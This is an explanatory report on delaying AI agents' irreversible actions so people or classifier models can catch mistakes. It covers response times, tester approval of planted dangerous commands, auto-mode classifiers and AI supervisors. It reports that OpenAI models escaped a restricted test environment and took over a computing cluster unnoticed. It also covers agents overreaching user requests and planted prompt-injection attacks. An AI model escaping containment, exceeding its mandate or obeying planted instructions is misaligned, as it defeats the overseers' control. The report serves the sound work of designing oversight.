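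The other two probabilities can matter more than the length of the hold. If a person reads 80% of the notices and recognises half of the mistakes in them, a ten-minute hold stops 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.82 = 33% of harmful actions. Extending the hold to an hour raises this only to 40%. Improving the notice so that the person recognises 90% of the mistakes would raise it to 59%, even with a ten-minute hold.

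Real results may be worse than the formula suggests, because a mistake that is hard to recognise usually also takes longer to find. The manager might need ten seconds to find a wrong price in the subject line and half an hour to find an error in the terms and conditions.

### People who are watching

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) report the closest figures for people supervising agents. They asked 16 employees of a large technology company to make short videos or simple web applications with an agent. With the ordinary interface, the median wait for the agent was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time away from it. They answered messages from a manager, shopped for a gift and looked at lunch menus.

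These figures probably understate how often people looked away. One participant kept the agent's tab open but picked up a phone, which the software would have recorded as staying on the tab. Watching isn't reliable either. In earlier interviews with 12 people who use agents every day, one said they missed the end of a run "all the time" despite watching for it, and another said of an agent's log, "I don't know what it's doing."

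A better display can keep people at the screen. When Pu and colleagues added a side panel that listed the agent's decisions and let users ask questions about them, participants left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits. But participants also found the work more mentally demanding, so they might not stay that attentive all day.

Some users hardly supervise their agents. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. One of the four groups they identified rarely intervened, and another tended to step in late and finish the task by hand. On the standard tasks the agent took about 13 seconds per step, which gave an attentive user some time to react. The study measured how long people kept control after stepping in, but it did not measure how quickly they stepped in.

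The same person may also watch some tasks more closely than others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners adjust their monitoring to the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue. A company that measures response times on a quiet morning may therefore underestimate them for a busy afternoon.

### People with a phone nearby

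A user who has turned to other work will probably learn about a held action from a phone notification. *Investigating the Effects of Mood & Usage Behaviour on Notification Response Time* (Heinisch, Gao and colleagues, 2021) measured how long 18 university staff took to open the relevant app after 40,290 notifications. The staff responded to 54% of them within five minutes, 76% within an hour and 94% within a day.

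The median was therefore under five minutes, close to the figure assumed earlier, but the slow responses were much slower than assumed. A lognormal curve that fits these percentages has a median of about three minutes and a *σ* of about 4 instead of 1. On that curve, a ten-minute hold covers about 61% of responses instead of 82%. A one-hour hold misses about a quarter of responses, whereas under the earlier assumption it covered almost all of them.

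Response times also differed greatly between people. One participant responded to 87% of notifications within an hour and another to only 32%. The same delay for everyone would protect the first person's work much better than the second's, so a company should measure the response times of the people who will receive the notices.

Most of the notifications came from communication apps, and few were probably as urgent as a warning about an agent. People might answer a clearly marked warning faster, but they might also put it off if it requires work. Heinisch and colleagues sent volunteers 12,352 short questionnaires during the study, and the volunteers answered only 28% of them.

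The delay needed also depends on how the person is notified. *NotiMind* (2017) cites a large 2014 study in which the median weekend response time was 3.5 minutes for messaging apps and 27.7 minutes for email. A ten-minute hold announced by email would therefore usually end before the recipient had looked at the notice.

### People on call

Companies that run online services have engineers on call to answer alerts at any hour, and these engineers probably respond faster than an ordinary manager would. *What does good incident management look like?*, published by incident.io, which sells incident management software, analyses more than 100,000 incidents. The median time from an alert to the first message from a person was between 4.1 and 4.7 minutes, depending on company size, and nearly twice as long overnight.

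Sending a message shows only that somebody has started work. The median time from the alert to confirming a real problem was 13 minutes at small companies and about 20 at large ones. An engineer may have to examine several systems to confirm a problem, so judging a single email should often be quicker, but checking an agent's database command could easily take as long.

Letting people extend a hold could allow for this difference. An engineer who sees the notice after five minutes but needs another 15 to investigate could press a button that stops the countdown. The action would then wait for approval, as with a permission prompt. The original hold would only need to last long enough for someone to see the notice and press the button.

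The company also has to allow for people who don't respond. According to the incident.io report, 16% to 17% of alerts go to another person because the first does nothing. If the system waits five minutes before it calls a second person, a ten-minute hold leaves that person five minutes. With the assumed median response time of four minutes and *σ* of 1, the second person would respond in time in only 59% of cases.

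Calling everyone at once would save those five minutes, but each person may assume that someone else will handle the alert. PagerDuty's *The State of Digital Operations* (2021) attributes unacknowledged alerts to such unclear responsibility. It would be safer to call one named person and allow a short time for a response before calling the next.

PagerDuty, which also sells alerting software, reports that its larger customers cut their average time to acknowledge an alert from six minutes to under four as they gained experience. Responses were 40% to 50% faster at companies whose staff used its phone app more. But a person can acknowledge an alert by pressing a button in bed, before looking into the problem. PagerDuty also counts an incident as critical only if somebody acknowledges it within four hours. If its averages use this definition, they leave out the slowest cases, which a company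 most needs to know about when it sets a hold.

All of these figures assume that an alert reaches somebody. In July 2026, models from OpenAI broke out of a restricted test environment during an evaluation and reached other systems. According to a blog post by the AI company TinyFish, security software detected signs of this but rated them unimportant and alerted nobody. The models took about 17,600 actions over roughly 105 hours before the response team cut off their access. They averaged fewer than three actions a minute, so a rate limit of ten a minute might hardly have slowed them. Within 13 hours they had gone from controlling one program in a computing cluster to controlling all of them, so even a response the next day would have come too late.

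### Regaining the thread

Someone who returns to the agent after other work also has to remember what it was doing and why. The nearest comparison is research on automated cars. TinyFish describes a simulator study in which 79 people took over the driving. Those who had been reading or watching a video took hold of the wheel as quickly as those who had been watching the road, but then drifted 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the centre of the lane.

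TinyFish also cites a 2026 review which found that drivers needed two to three times as long to reach acceptable control as to take over. At the same ratio, a user who took ten seconds to turn to the agent's window would need another 20 to 30 seconds to make a sound decision. But drivers are practised and can see the road, so a user who has to work out what an unfamiliar command is for may need much longer.

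The notice can shorten this step by restating what the user asked for and why the agent wants to take this action. For the price email, it could show the manager's original request next to the draft, so the manager would not have to search through the conversation during the countdown.

### The proposal for a five-second minimum

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on targets such as ships and aircraft. It would exempt systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, because those systems may have only milliseconds to react. Commanders could waive the minimum when an operation required it, and the armed forces could set longer waits.

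ARI bases the five-second figure partly on studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. These suggest that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic understanding of the situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. By this evidence, an operator given five seconds would still be learning useful things when the time ran out.

The operator's task also looks harder than the driver's. ARI opens with an imagined naval officer who receives a recommendation to attack a boat. The officer would want to know whether the radio signal the system detected came from the boat in the satellite image, and whether the system's training data included boats of that type. The officer could hardly ask either question in five seconds, let alone get an answer.

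For an upper limit, ARI cites research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made targets harder to identify. That research is about outdated information rather than time to think, so it doesn't show that a ten-second wait would do harm if the display keeps updating while the operator considers the recommendation. A longer wait could still give the enemy time to act, which is ARI's other reason for keeping the minimum short.

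ARI's real-life example is one of the Patriot system's friendly-fire incidents in 2003, when it shot down a British Tornado aircraft. The operator had less than ten seconds. ARI accepts that this doesn't prove five seconds would have prevented the incident. If anything, it suggests that five seconds is too short, since a trained operator may have had nearly twice as long and still failed to prevent the attack.

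ARI also doesn't specify whether the weapon fires if the operator does nothing. If it fires by default, the operator has only five seconds to respond, and even if half of all operators could decide that quickly, the other half would be too late.

The case for the proposal is therefore that five seconds is better than none, and ARI presents it as a minimum that the armed forces can build on. Five seconds is a poor model for holds on AI agents, which seldom face an enemy and can usually wait longer. At four words a second, a person can read about 20 words in that time. That might be enough to notice the wrong folder name in a short command, but not to find a wrong price in an email.

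### Choosing a length

The right length depends mainly on where the person is. The lengths in the table below are estimates based on the evidence above, and a company should replace them with its own measurements when it has them.

A user who is watching needs perhaps 20 seconds to step in, including seven to understand the situation and the rest to read a short notice and click. A delay of 30 to 60 seconds therefore leaves some margin. The countdown should stop whenever the user leaves the agent's window, since people often do. The delay should be longer if the user has to read a long document.

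An hour is enough time for someone nearby to get to about three quarters of phone notifications. Reaching 94% would take a whole day, and few tasks can be delayed that long. An action that would do serious and permanent harm should therefore wait for approval rather than go ahead when a delay ends.

For a person on call, the median time to confirm a problem was 13 to 20 minutes. With a *σ* of 1, a one-hour hold covers 86% to 94% of responses. If responses take twice as long at night, the hold must be two hours for the same coverage. During the day, a 20-minute hold is enough if people can extend it with one click, because about 93% of people would have started work by then.

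When nobody is on call, the delay has to last until someone returns and has time to read the notice, which is about three days over an ordinary weekend. Few companies would let an agent's work wait that long, so a grace period is more practical for actions the system can reverse. Cloud services already offer grace periods of 48 hours to 90 days for deletions.

| Supervision | Likely response | Defensible hold | What else it needs |
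|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the agent | Within about 20 seconds for a short notice | 30 to 60 seconds | A countdown that stops when the user leaves the window |
| Nearby, doing other work | About half within 5 minutes and three quarters within an hour | 1 hour | A cancel button in the phone notice, and approval for serious irreversible actions |
| On call | 4 to 5 minutes to start work and 13 to 20 to confirm a problem, or roughly double at night | 1 hour by day and 2 hours at night, or 20 minutes by day if one click extends the hold | A second person to call if the first doesn't respond |
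| Away, with nobody on call | After the person returns | The whole absence plus a few working hours, or about 3 days for a weekend | A grace period where the action is reversible, and approval where it isn't |

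## Do people catch the mistake when they are given time?

Even a long hold stops a mistake only if somebody recognises it. The earlier examples assumed that people recognise half the mistakes, but the largest experiment on permission prompts for coding agents suggests a much lower figure, at least when people can answer immediately.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

In 2026 Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

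*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a classifier model sorts actions into safe and dangerous and answers in the user's place. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would explain the drop. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Auto mode's results did not change with session length.

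The testers would have added little as a second check. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, and 110 would have got past both.

The study has three important limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so somebody guarding a real customer database might read more carefully. The prompts imposed no wait, so the results don't show what the same people would do if they had to pause. Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The gap is so large that these limits probably don't reverse it, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to every overseer. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live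 systems themselves.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task.

### Plans and single requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This may be because people concentrate when they face a few large decisions instead of many small ones. If so, a company could drop most of the prompts and ask its staff to approve one plan instead.

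Rejection rates can't show whether users catch more mistakes in plans than in single commands. Most single commands are probably safe and routine, so even a very careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, even if they found nothing dangerous in it. A fair test would plant equally serious mistakes in plans and single commands, then compare what share of the mistakes users catch in each.

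*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, then saw about 11 prompts on average.

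Fewer prompts did not improve decisions. When an overreaching action came up, people who saw all 18 prompts approved it 40% of the time, compared with 46% for people whose prompts a model had filtered and 67% for people who had set rules. People with filtered prompts spent about 12 seconds on each one, compared with about 8 seconds for those who saw everything, but they did not refuse overreaching actions more often.

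There are reasons for caution. Overreach isn't always harmful, and most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some people directly to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anybody, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a company cut 200 prompts to ten.

People can accept plans uncritically too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI. Three of the five contained a planted error, and people judged these less accurately than the sound ones. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, about what would happen if a step changed, or both. None of these sets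 of questions significantly reduced acceptance of faulty work compared with asking no questions. Questions about assumptions did better than questions about changed steps, but participants considered the questions about changed steps more helpful.

What people review may matter more than how many decisions they face. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey relies on self-reports, but the pattern makes sense. Developers expect to answer for the code, while a command can look like a minor step towards it, even if it deletes something that never appears in the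 code.

In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.5% sooner when the software asked them to check at chosen points during the task instead of only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. An early check can save work because later steps often build on the mistake. The comparison measured time and did not test whether people overlooked fewer mistakes.

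### Making people wait

Most experiments on enforced waiting concern advice from a computer, not an agent's actions. In the best known, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. In one design, people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In another, they had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, and in a third, they had to click a button to see it.

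When the AI was wrong, people using these three designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. People with no AI help found it 49% of the time, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The 27% is an average across the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so the wait did not clearly work better or worse than making people answer first.

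Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people did no better with the three designs than when they saw the suggestion immediately. They also found the designs more complex, and gave the lowest ratings to those that did most to stop them following bad advice. A company that chose the delay its users liked best could end up with the least effective one.

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with simple visual recognition tasks. When the algorithm took longer to respond, people followed its good advice more and its bad advice somewhat less. In interviews, they said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

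In both cases the wait came before the advice, which gave people time to form their own opinion. A hold reverses the order. The manager sees what the agent is about to do and then has time to object. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a pause that came after the advice. Participants answered 30 science questions with an AI's help and rated their trust in it after each one. Whenever the rating was above 8 out of 10, the software showed the AI's answer and then made them wait ten seconds before giving a final decision. With the pause, they accepted wrong answers less often.

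This is encouraging for holds, but the participants had worked out their own answer to each question before they saw the AI's. They also had little to do during the ten seconds except think. A manager notified about an email usually hasn't done that work and can spend the whole hold on something else.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried showing people reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. When trust was high, this cut reliance on wrong answers by 10% to 23%. Showing the reasons with every answer generally worked less well, which suggests people start to ignore a warning they always see. A wait before every action may lose its effect in the same way.

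Waiting can even make people trust a machine more. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan and Yin, 2026) varied how long a language model took to begin its answer. People who waited nine or 20 seconds rated the answers as more thoughtful and useful than people who waited two seconds, and participants interpreted delays as the AI deliberating. But in the nine studies described in Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, with 1,928 participants, people judged an algorithm's predictions to be of lower quality when they were slow. People may expect a chatbot to think but a forecasting program to calculate instantly. A message such as "thinking" could mislead them during a hold, so the software should tell them that the agent has finished deciding and that the time is for them to check.

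Spending more time on a decision doesn't guarantee a better one. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake deliberated longer but relied more on the AI even when it was wrong.

Sometimes the notice doesn't include the information a user needs to catch the mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. A user can't tell from the command which files the script will change, however long they study it.

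A better display may not be enough either. In the user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small errors with large effects when they read an agent's log. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not noticeably more accurate.

### Letting another model use the delay

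The harness can also give a held action to another model, which, unlike a person, doesn't tire after 50 prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check, because these actions either change nothing or are easy to review later. A classifier model checks most other actions before they run.

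The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so instructions hidden in them can't reach it directly. This partly answers the worry that such instructions could hijack the classifier along with the agent.

The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision on whether to block an action, and this check is set to err toward blocking. If the decision is to block, the model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step. In a test on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the slower one reduced this to 0.4%. But the slower check also cleared some actions that should have been blocked, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real actions that went beyond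 what the user wanted.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what the request meant and could often settle such a question at once. People may therefore be better than a model at judging whether they asked for a command, though the model may be better at judging whether it is dangerous.

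A company could use both checks by asking the user whenever the quick one flags a call and the slower one does not. That might recover up to ten percentage points of the misses. But the user would also have to review about 810 harmless calls in every 10,000, and might soon start approving them by habit.

### ReplayRCA's supervisors

The most direct test of AI supervision before irreversible actions is in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026). Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents pay refunds, cancel orders, email customers and adjust stock. They showed five supervising models 87 recorded runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

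Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and the action the agent was about to take. It could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could intervene only once per run and didn't know how the run would end. Canale and Soulis then restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention and let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its own. The difference in success rates measures how much the intervention helped, after allowing for agents that would have recovered anyway.

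On the failing runs, the supervisors raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. All five intervened in at least 59 of the 62 runs, but they had more trouble choosing the right moment and the right correction. GPT-6.1 Sol, the weakest supervisor, raised the success rate by 31 points live, but by 45 when it saw the whole run afterwards and knew that it had failed. During live runs, it often stepped in early and made the agent read another document or order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards.

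Needless intervention did almost no measurable harm. The supervisors interrupted between one and eight of the 25 runs that were going to succeed, and success rates on those runs rose by 0 to 0.8 points. Usually the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent's own, and the agent still finished the task. Canale and Soulis subtract five points for every intervention, which gives net scores of 18 to 29 points across all 87 runs. They assumed the size of this penalty rather than measuring the harm an interruption does.

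Real interruptions could do more harm than Canale and Soulis's results suggest. They kept only successful runs that succeeded at least 80% of the time when replayed, so these runs were probably hard to disrupt. Blocking an urgent payment could also cost a company money even if the agent recovers later.

False alarms would also be much more common relative to real ones. In the experiment, 71% of runs were heading for failure. If only one in 100 were, a supervisor that interrupts 4% of good runs would stop about four of them for every bad one. A supervisor that interrupts 32%, the highest rate in the experiment, would stop about 32.

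The two best supervisors, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also reasoned the most, producing about 5,900 and 8,700 text tokens per check, compared with 1,000 to 1,800 for the others. At 100 tokens a second, each check would take about 60 to 90 seconds instead of 10 to 18. Five models are too few to show that longer reasoning caused the better results, but a model at least spends the time on the action it is checking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a small model that anyone can download, so this kind of supervision may not need the most expensive models.

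### Using a delay when attention is short

If people recognise only 14% of dangerous commands, a hold that relies on them alone can't stop more than 14%, however long it is. It would be better to use the time for an automatic check and call a person only about the actions it flags.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a checker would flag about four harmless calls a day, along with most of the dangerous ones. Most people could examine five calls a day properly, which nobody can do for all 1,000. The other calls would wait only for the checker to finish. A flagged call should wait for approval even after the time runs out, because the check has already given a reason to doubt it.

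Yan's experiment shows that filtering alone is not enough. The model passed every overreaching action to the users, who still approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action neutrally, without recommending an answer. Users might reject more of these actions if the notice gave the checker's objection, such as "this would delete 7,000 files outside the folder you named". Srinivasan and Thomason's results suggest this, although they come from science questions and medical diagnoses.

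A grace period requires even less attention when an action can be undone, because people can notice the damage itself, as they did at PocketOS. The email to 500 customers can't be unsent, so the checker, or the person it calls, has to find the wrong price before the message goes out.

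## What does slowing an agent cost in usefulness?

The cost of a delay depends on how many actions wait, how long each one waits, and whether the agent has anything else to do in the meantime:

added time = number of delayed actions × length of the delay − time the agent spends on other useful work while it waits

*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) uses a similar sum to calculate an agent's ordinary running time. If the agent takes one step at a time, every second spent on a step adds a second to the task.

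### The cost over 1,000 actions

Suppose a large task takes an agent 1,000 actions. A blanket delay of ten seconds, applied to every action, would add about 2 hours 47 minutes. The web agent that Guo and colleagues studied took about 13 seconds per step, so 1,000 steps would take about 3 hours 37 minutes without a delay, and the delay would lengthen the task by 77%. If a faster model cut each step to five seconds, the same delay would triple the running time. Ten seconds is also too short for most people to step in. A blanket delay of 30 seconds, about the shortest that suits a user who is watching, would add 8 hours 20 minutes.

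A selective delay applies only to actions judged risky or irreversible. If eight of the 1,000 actions are irreversible and each of those waits ten minutes, the delays add 80 minutes. Those eight actions wait 60 times as long as they would under the ten-second blanket delay, but the total delay is less than half as long.

Selective holds lose this advantage if the system wrongly holds too many actions. If a classifier wrongly holds 5% of the other 992 actions, the roughly 50 extra holds add another 8 hours 20 minutes. Ten-minute selective holds add less time than the ten-second blanket delay only if there are no more than eight false holds in the whole task. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, there would be about four, and all the holds together would add two hours.

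Checking an agent's actions also takes time. One second per check adds 17 minutes over 1,000 actions. The most careful supervisors in the simulated online shop needed 60 to 90 seconds per check. That would add 17 to 25 hours if they checked all 1,000 actions, but 8 to 12 minutes if they checked just the eight irreversible ones.

Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* how the coding tool Cursor limits the delay from reviewing an agent's commands. Most commands never reach its classifier because they are on a list of permitted commands or run in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can do little damage. The classifier is a small model. Cursor found that models that reasoned less weren't always faster, because a model that had trouble interpreting a command could take longer and still give a worse answer.

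### How many actions are irreversible

The figure of eight in 1,000 comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. Claude classified each call using the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point, and judged 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

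The percentage is a rough guide, even though the sample is very large. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff couldn't read the conversations to check Claude's answers, although they validated the methods on internal data. Claude assessed each call separately and couldn't always distinguish real payments or trades from tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit and test the same files hundreds of times. Sampling by call gives such long tasks more weight than short ones that end in a payment or an email. The data dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and people have since given agents more kinds of work.

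Other kinds of tasks can involve far more actions that deserve a delay. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applied a cautious rule to 1,209 recorded runs of agents doing harmless test tasks. The rule would have stopped the agent to ask for approval at 1,904 of 8,761 tool calls, or 22%. It covered more actions than Anthropic's category because it included those that could be reversed at some cost or with somebody's help.

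These tasks were short, with about seven calls and 1.6 stops each. If each stop were a ten-minute hold, the average task would take 16 minutes longer, which hardly matters for a task that runs overnight but is far too slow for a customer talking to the agent. Only 119 of the 770 tasks the agent completed successfully would have run without a stop. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, but a newer one would still have to send the same emails and make the same payments. A company should count the irreversible actions in its own agents' logs before relying on the 0.8% figure.

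### Choosing what to delay

Reversibility is the natural place to start. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a default level of freedom for the agent. Their defaults rely on approval, but a company could add the delays in the last column.

| Class | Illustration | Default from Waghmare and Sufi | Where a delay could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | Act freely | None |
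| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify | A grace period |
| Compensable | Making a booking with a small cancellation fee | Ask, or use an approved budget | A hold above the budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing who may log in | Ask every time | A hold for minor changes, approval for the rest |
| Irreversible | Emailing customers | Never act alone | A hold for routine messages, approval for serious ones |

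AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a simpler version with three tiers, in which the agent acts freely, acts and notifies someone, or waits for approval.

Waghmare and Sufi count an action as restorable only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change, so having a backup isn't enough. Restoring the backup can also destroy other people's work. In one test, an agent changed a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's edit every time, while a method that merged the two versions removed only the agent's change.

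Saving copies in advance may also remove fewer holds than a company hopes. Waghmare and Sufi used recorded runs to simulate saving a copy whenever an agent added text to a private file. This removed only one of the 1,904 stops in the harmless runs, because most of the stopped actions were of other kinds.

The size of an action's effect also matters in deciding whether to hold it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes that an agent consult a person if it is unlikely to succeed, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. The same approach works for holds, so deleting 7,000 files would trigger a hold even if a backup exists, because restoring them could take all day.

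Actions that affect people outside the organisation deserve particular caution, because the company can't make them forget what they have read. Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's software stops every call that could send data out unless the recipient is on an approved list. Such a list could also be used to delay the first payment to a new supplier but not later payments of a similar size. The software treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible. This is safe, but a company that adds many new tools will have many holds at first.

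A rule that stops fewer actions saves time but can miss more attacks. In other recorded runs, where attackers had planted instructions for the agent, the software stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could trace to a particular call. A simpler rule that stopped only high-severity actions would have caused 43% fewer stops in the harmless runs, but it caught only nine of the 29 attacks. A rule that stopped everything except reading caught 18, with almost as many stops as the software. Catching the other 11 depended on treating a visit to a web page as a way to leak data, so the software's 100% result may not carry over to other attacks.

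Many tools already carry labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive", under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own ratings of 481 tools. Following the labels would have skipped approval for 20 tools that needed it according to their ratings, and required approval for 41 that did not. Their ratings are uncertain too, since only 75 of the 148 that Sufi reviewed with an AI's help stayed the same. In one case, the AI suggested treating a browser's search tool as harmless because it had missed an option that saves the results to a file.

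A tool's name often doesn't provide enough information to decide whether to allow an action. Gomes and McPeak explain that Cursor's classifier can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it, and that it also considers whether the user asked for the action. Cursor runs the same test cases repeatedly, because a classifier that allows an action six times and blocks it four times probably has unclear instructions. Inconsistent holds would be especially frustrating for users, who couldn't plan around them.

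### Letting the agent work while it waits

The selective holds add 80 minutes only if the agent does nothing while it waits. If it always has at least ten minutes of other work, they add almost nothing. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a way to arrange this for laboratory tools that take minutes or hours. The harness immediately returns a message that the work is still running, so the model can start something else, and then alerts the model when the result arrives. A harness could handle held actions the same way.

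The total delay then depends on how many holds have to follow one another. If three of the eight irreversible actions each depend on the one before, their holds add up to 30 minutes, even if the other five add no delay. A hold on the last step also adds its full length, because the agent has no other work to do while it waits. The agent can therefore save time by announcing actions early. If it finishes writing the email to customers before the rest of the task, it can announce the email immediately and update the website during the ten-minute hold.

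A company can also hold several actions together. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes voice agents that work this way. While the user is still speaking, the agent can look things up, but the software holds every call that would change something. The model can edit or remove held calls, and removing one also cancels any that depend on it. Once the user has finished and the model has stopped revising its plan, the software releases each call as soon as the calls it depends on are complete. With strong models, these agents worked 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as ordinary ones, with a small loss of accuracy. They gained speed by working during the wait, so holding risky calls doesn't have to make an agent slow. But these waits last seconds and don't involve a reviewer.

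If a manager reviews the emails, a batch of eight could share one hold instead of each waiting ten minutes in turn. Checking eight emails at two minutes each takes 16 minutes, so the shared hold should last at least 20 minutes, which is still much less than the 80 minutes for eight separate holds. The manager should be able to cancel one email without stopping the other seven.

Some models have been bad at switching between tasks. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models two or three tasks at once and made them wait for the results of their tool calls. The best, GPT-4.1, completed every task correctly in only 38% of cases. A common mistake was continuing a task before a result it needed had arrived. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are probably much better. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate more than a thousand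 sub-agents and work for days. Even so, the harness should block any call that depends on a held one instead of relying on the model to track the dependency.

Long holds can also increase the bill. Providers can store the text that an agent has already processed, so the model doesn't have to process it again at every step. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra's prices per million text tokens as $0.40 to reuse stored text and $10 to store it for 30 minutes. Resuming an agent with 200,000 tokens of context would cost 8 cents after a ten-minute hold but $2 after an hour-long hold, if the agent did nothing in between and the stored text had expired. Eight hour-long holds would add about $15. Storing the text for 12 hours costs twice as much as for 30 minutes, which may be worthwhile if holds are long.

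### What interruptions cost in practice

The figures from real products are about approval prompts and blocked actions, not holds. Anthropic reports that on its Team and Enterprise plans, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) than people who don't. If the whole difference came from removing prompts, the other users would be completing a fifth fewer pull requests than they would without prompts.

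The true loss in usefulness is probably smaller. The comparison was between people who had chosen auto mode and people who hadn't, and programmers who rely heavily on agents have more reason to choose it. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of their value, since an agent that works without interruption may divide its work into more of them. Holds should reduce usefulness less than prompts do, because they don't depend on an answer.

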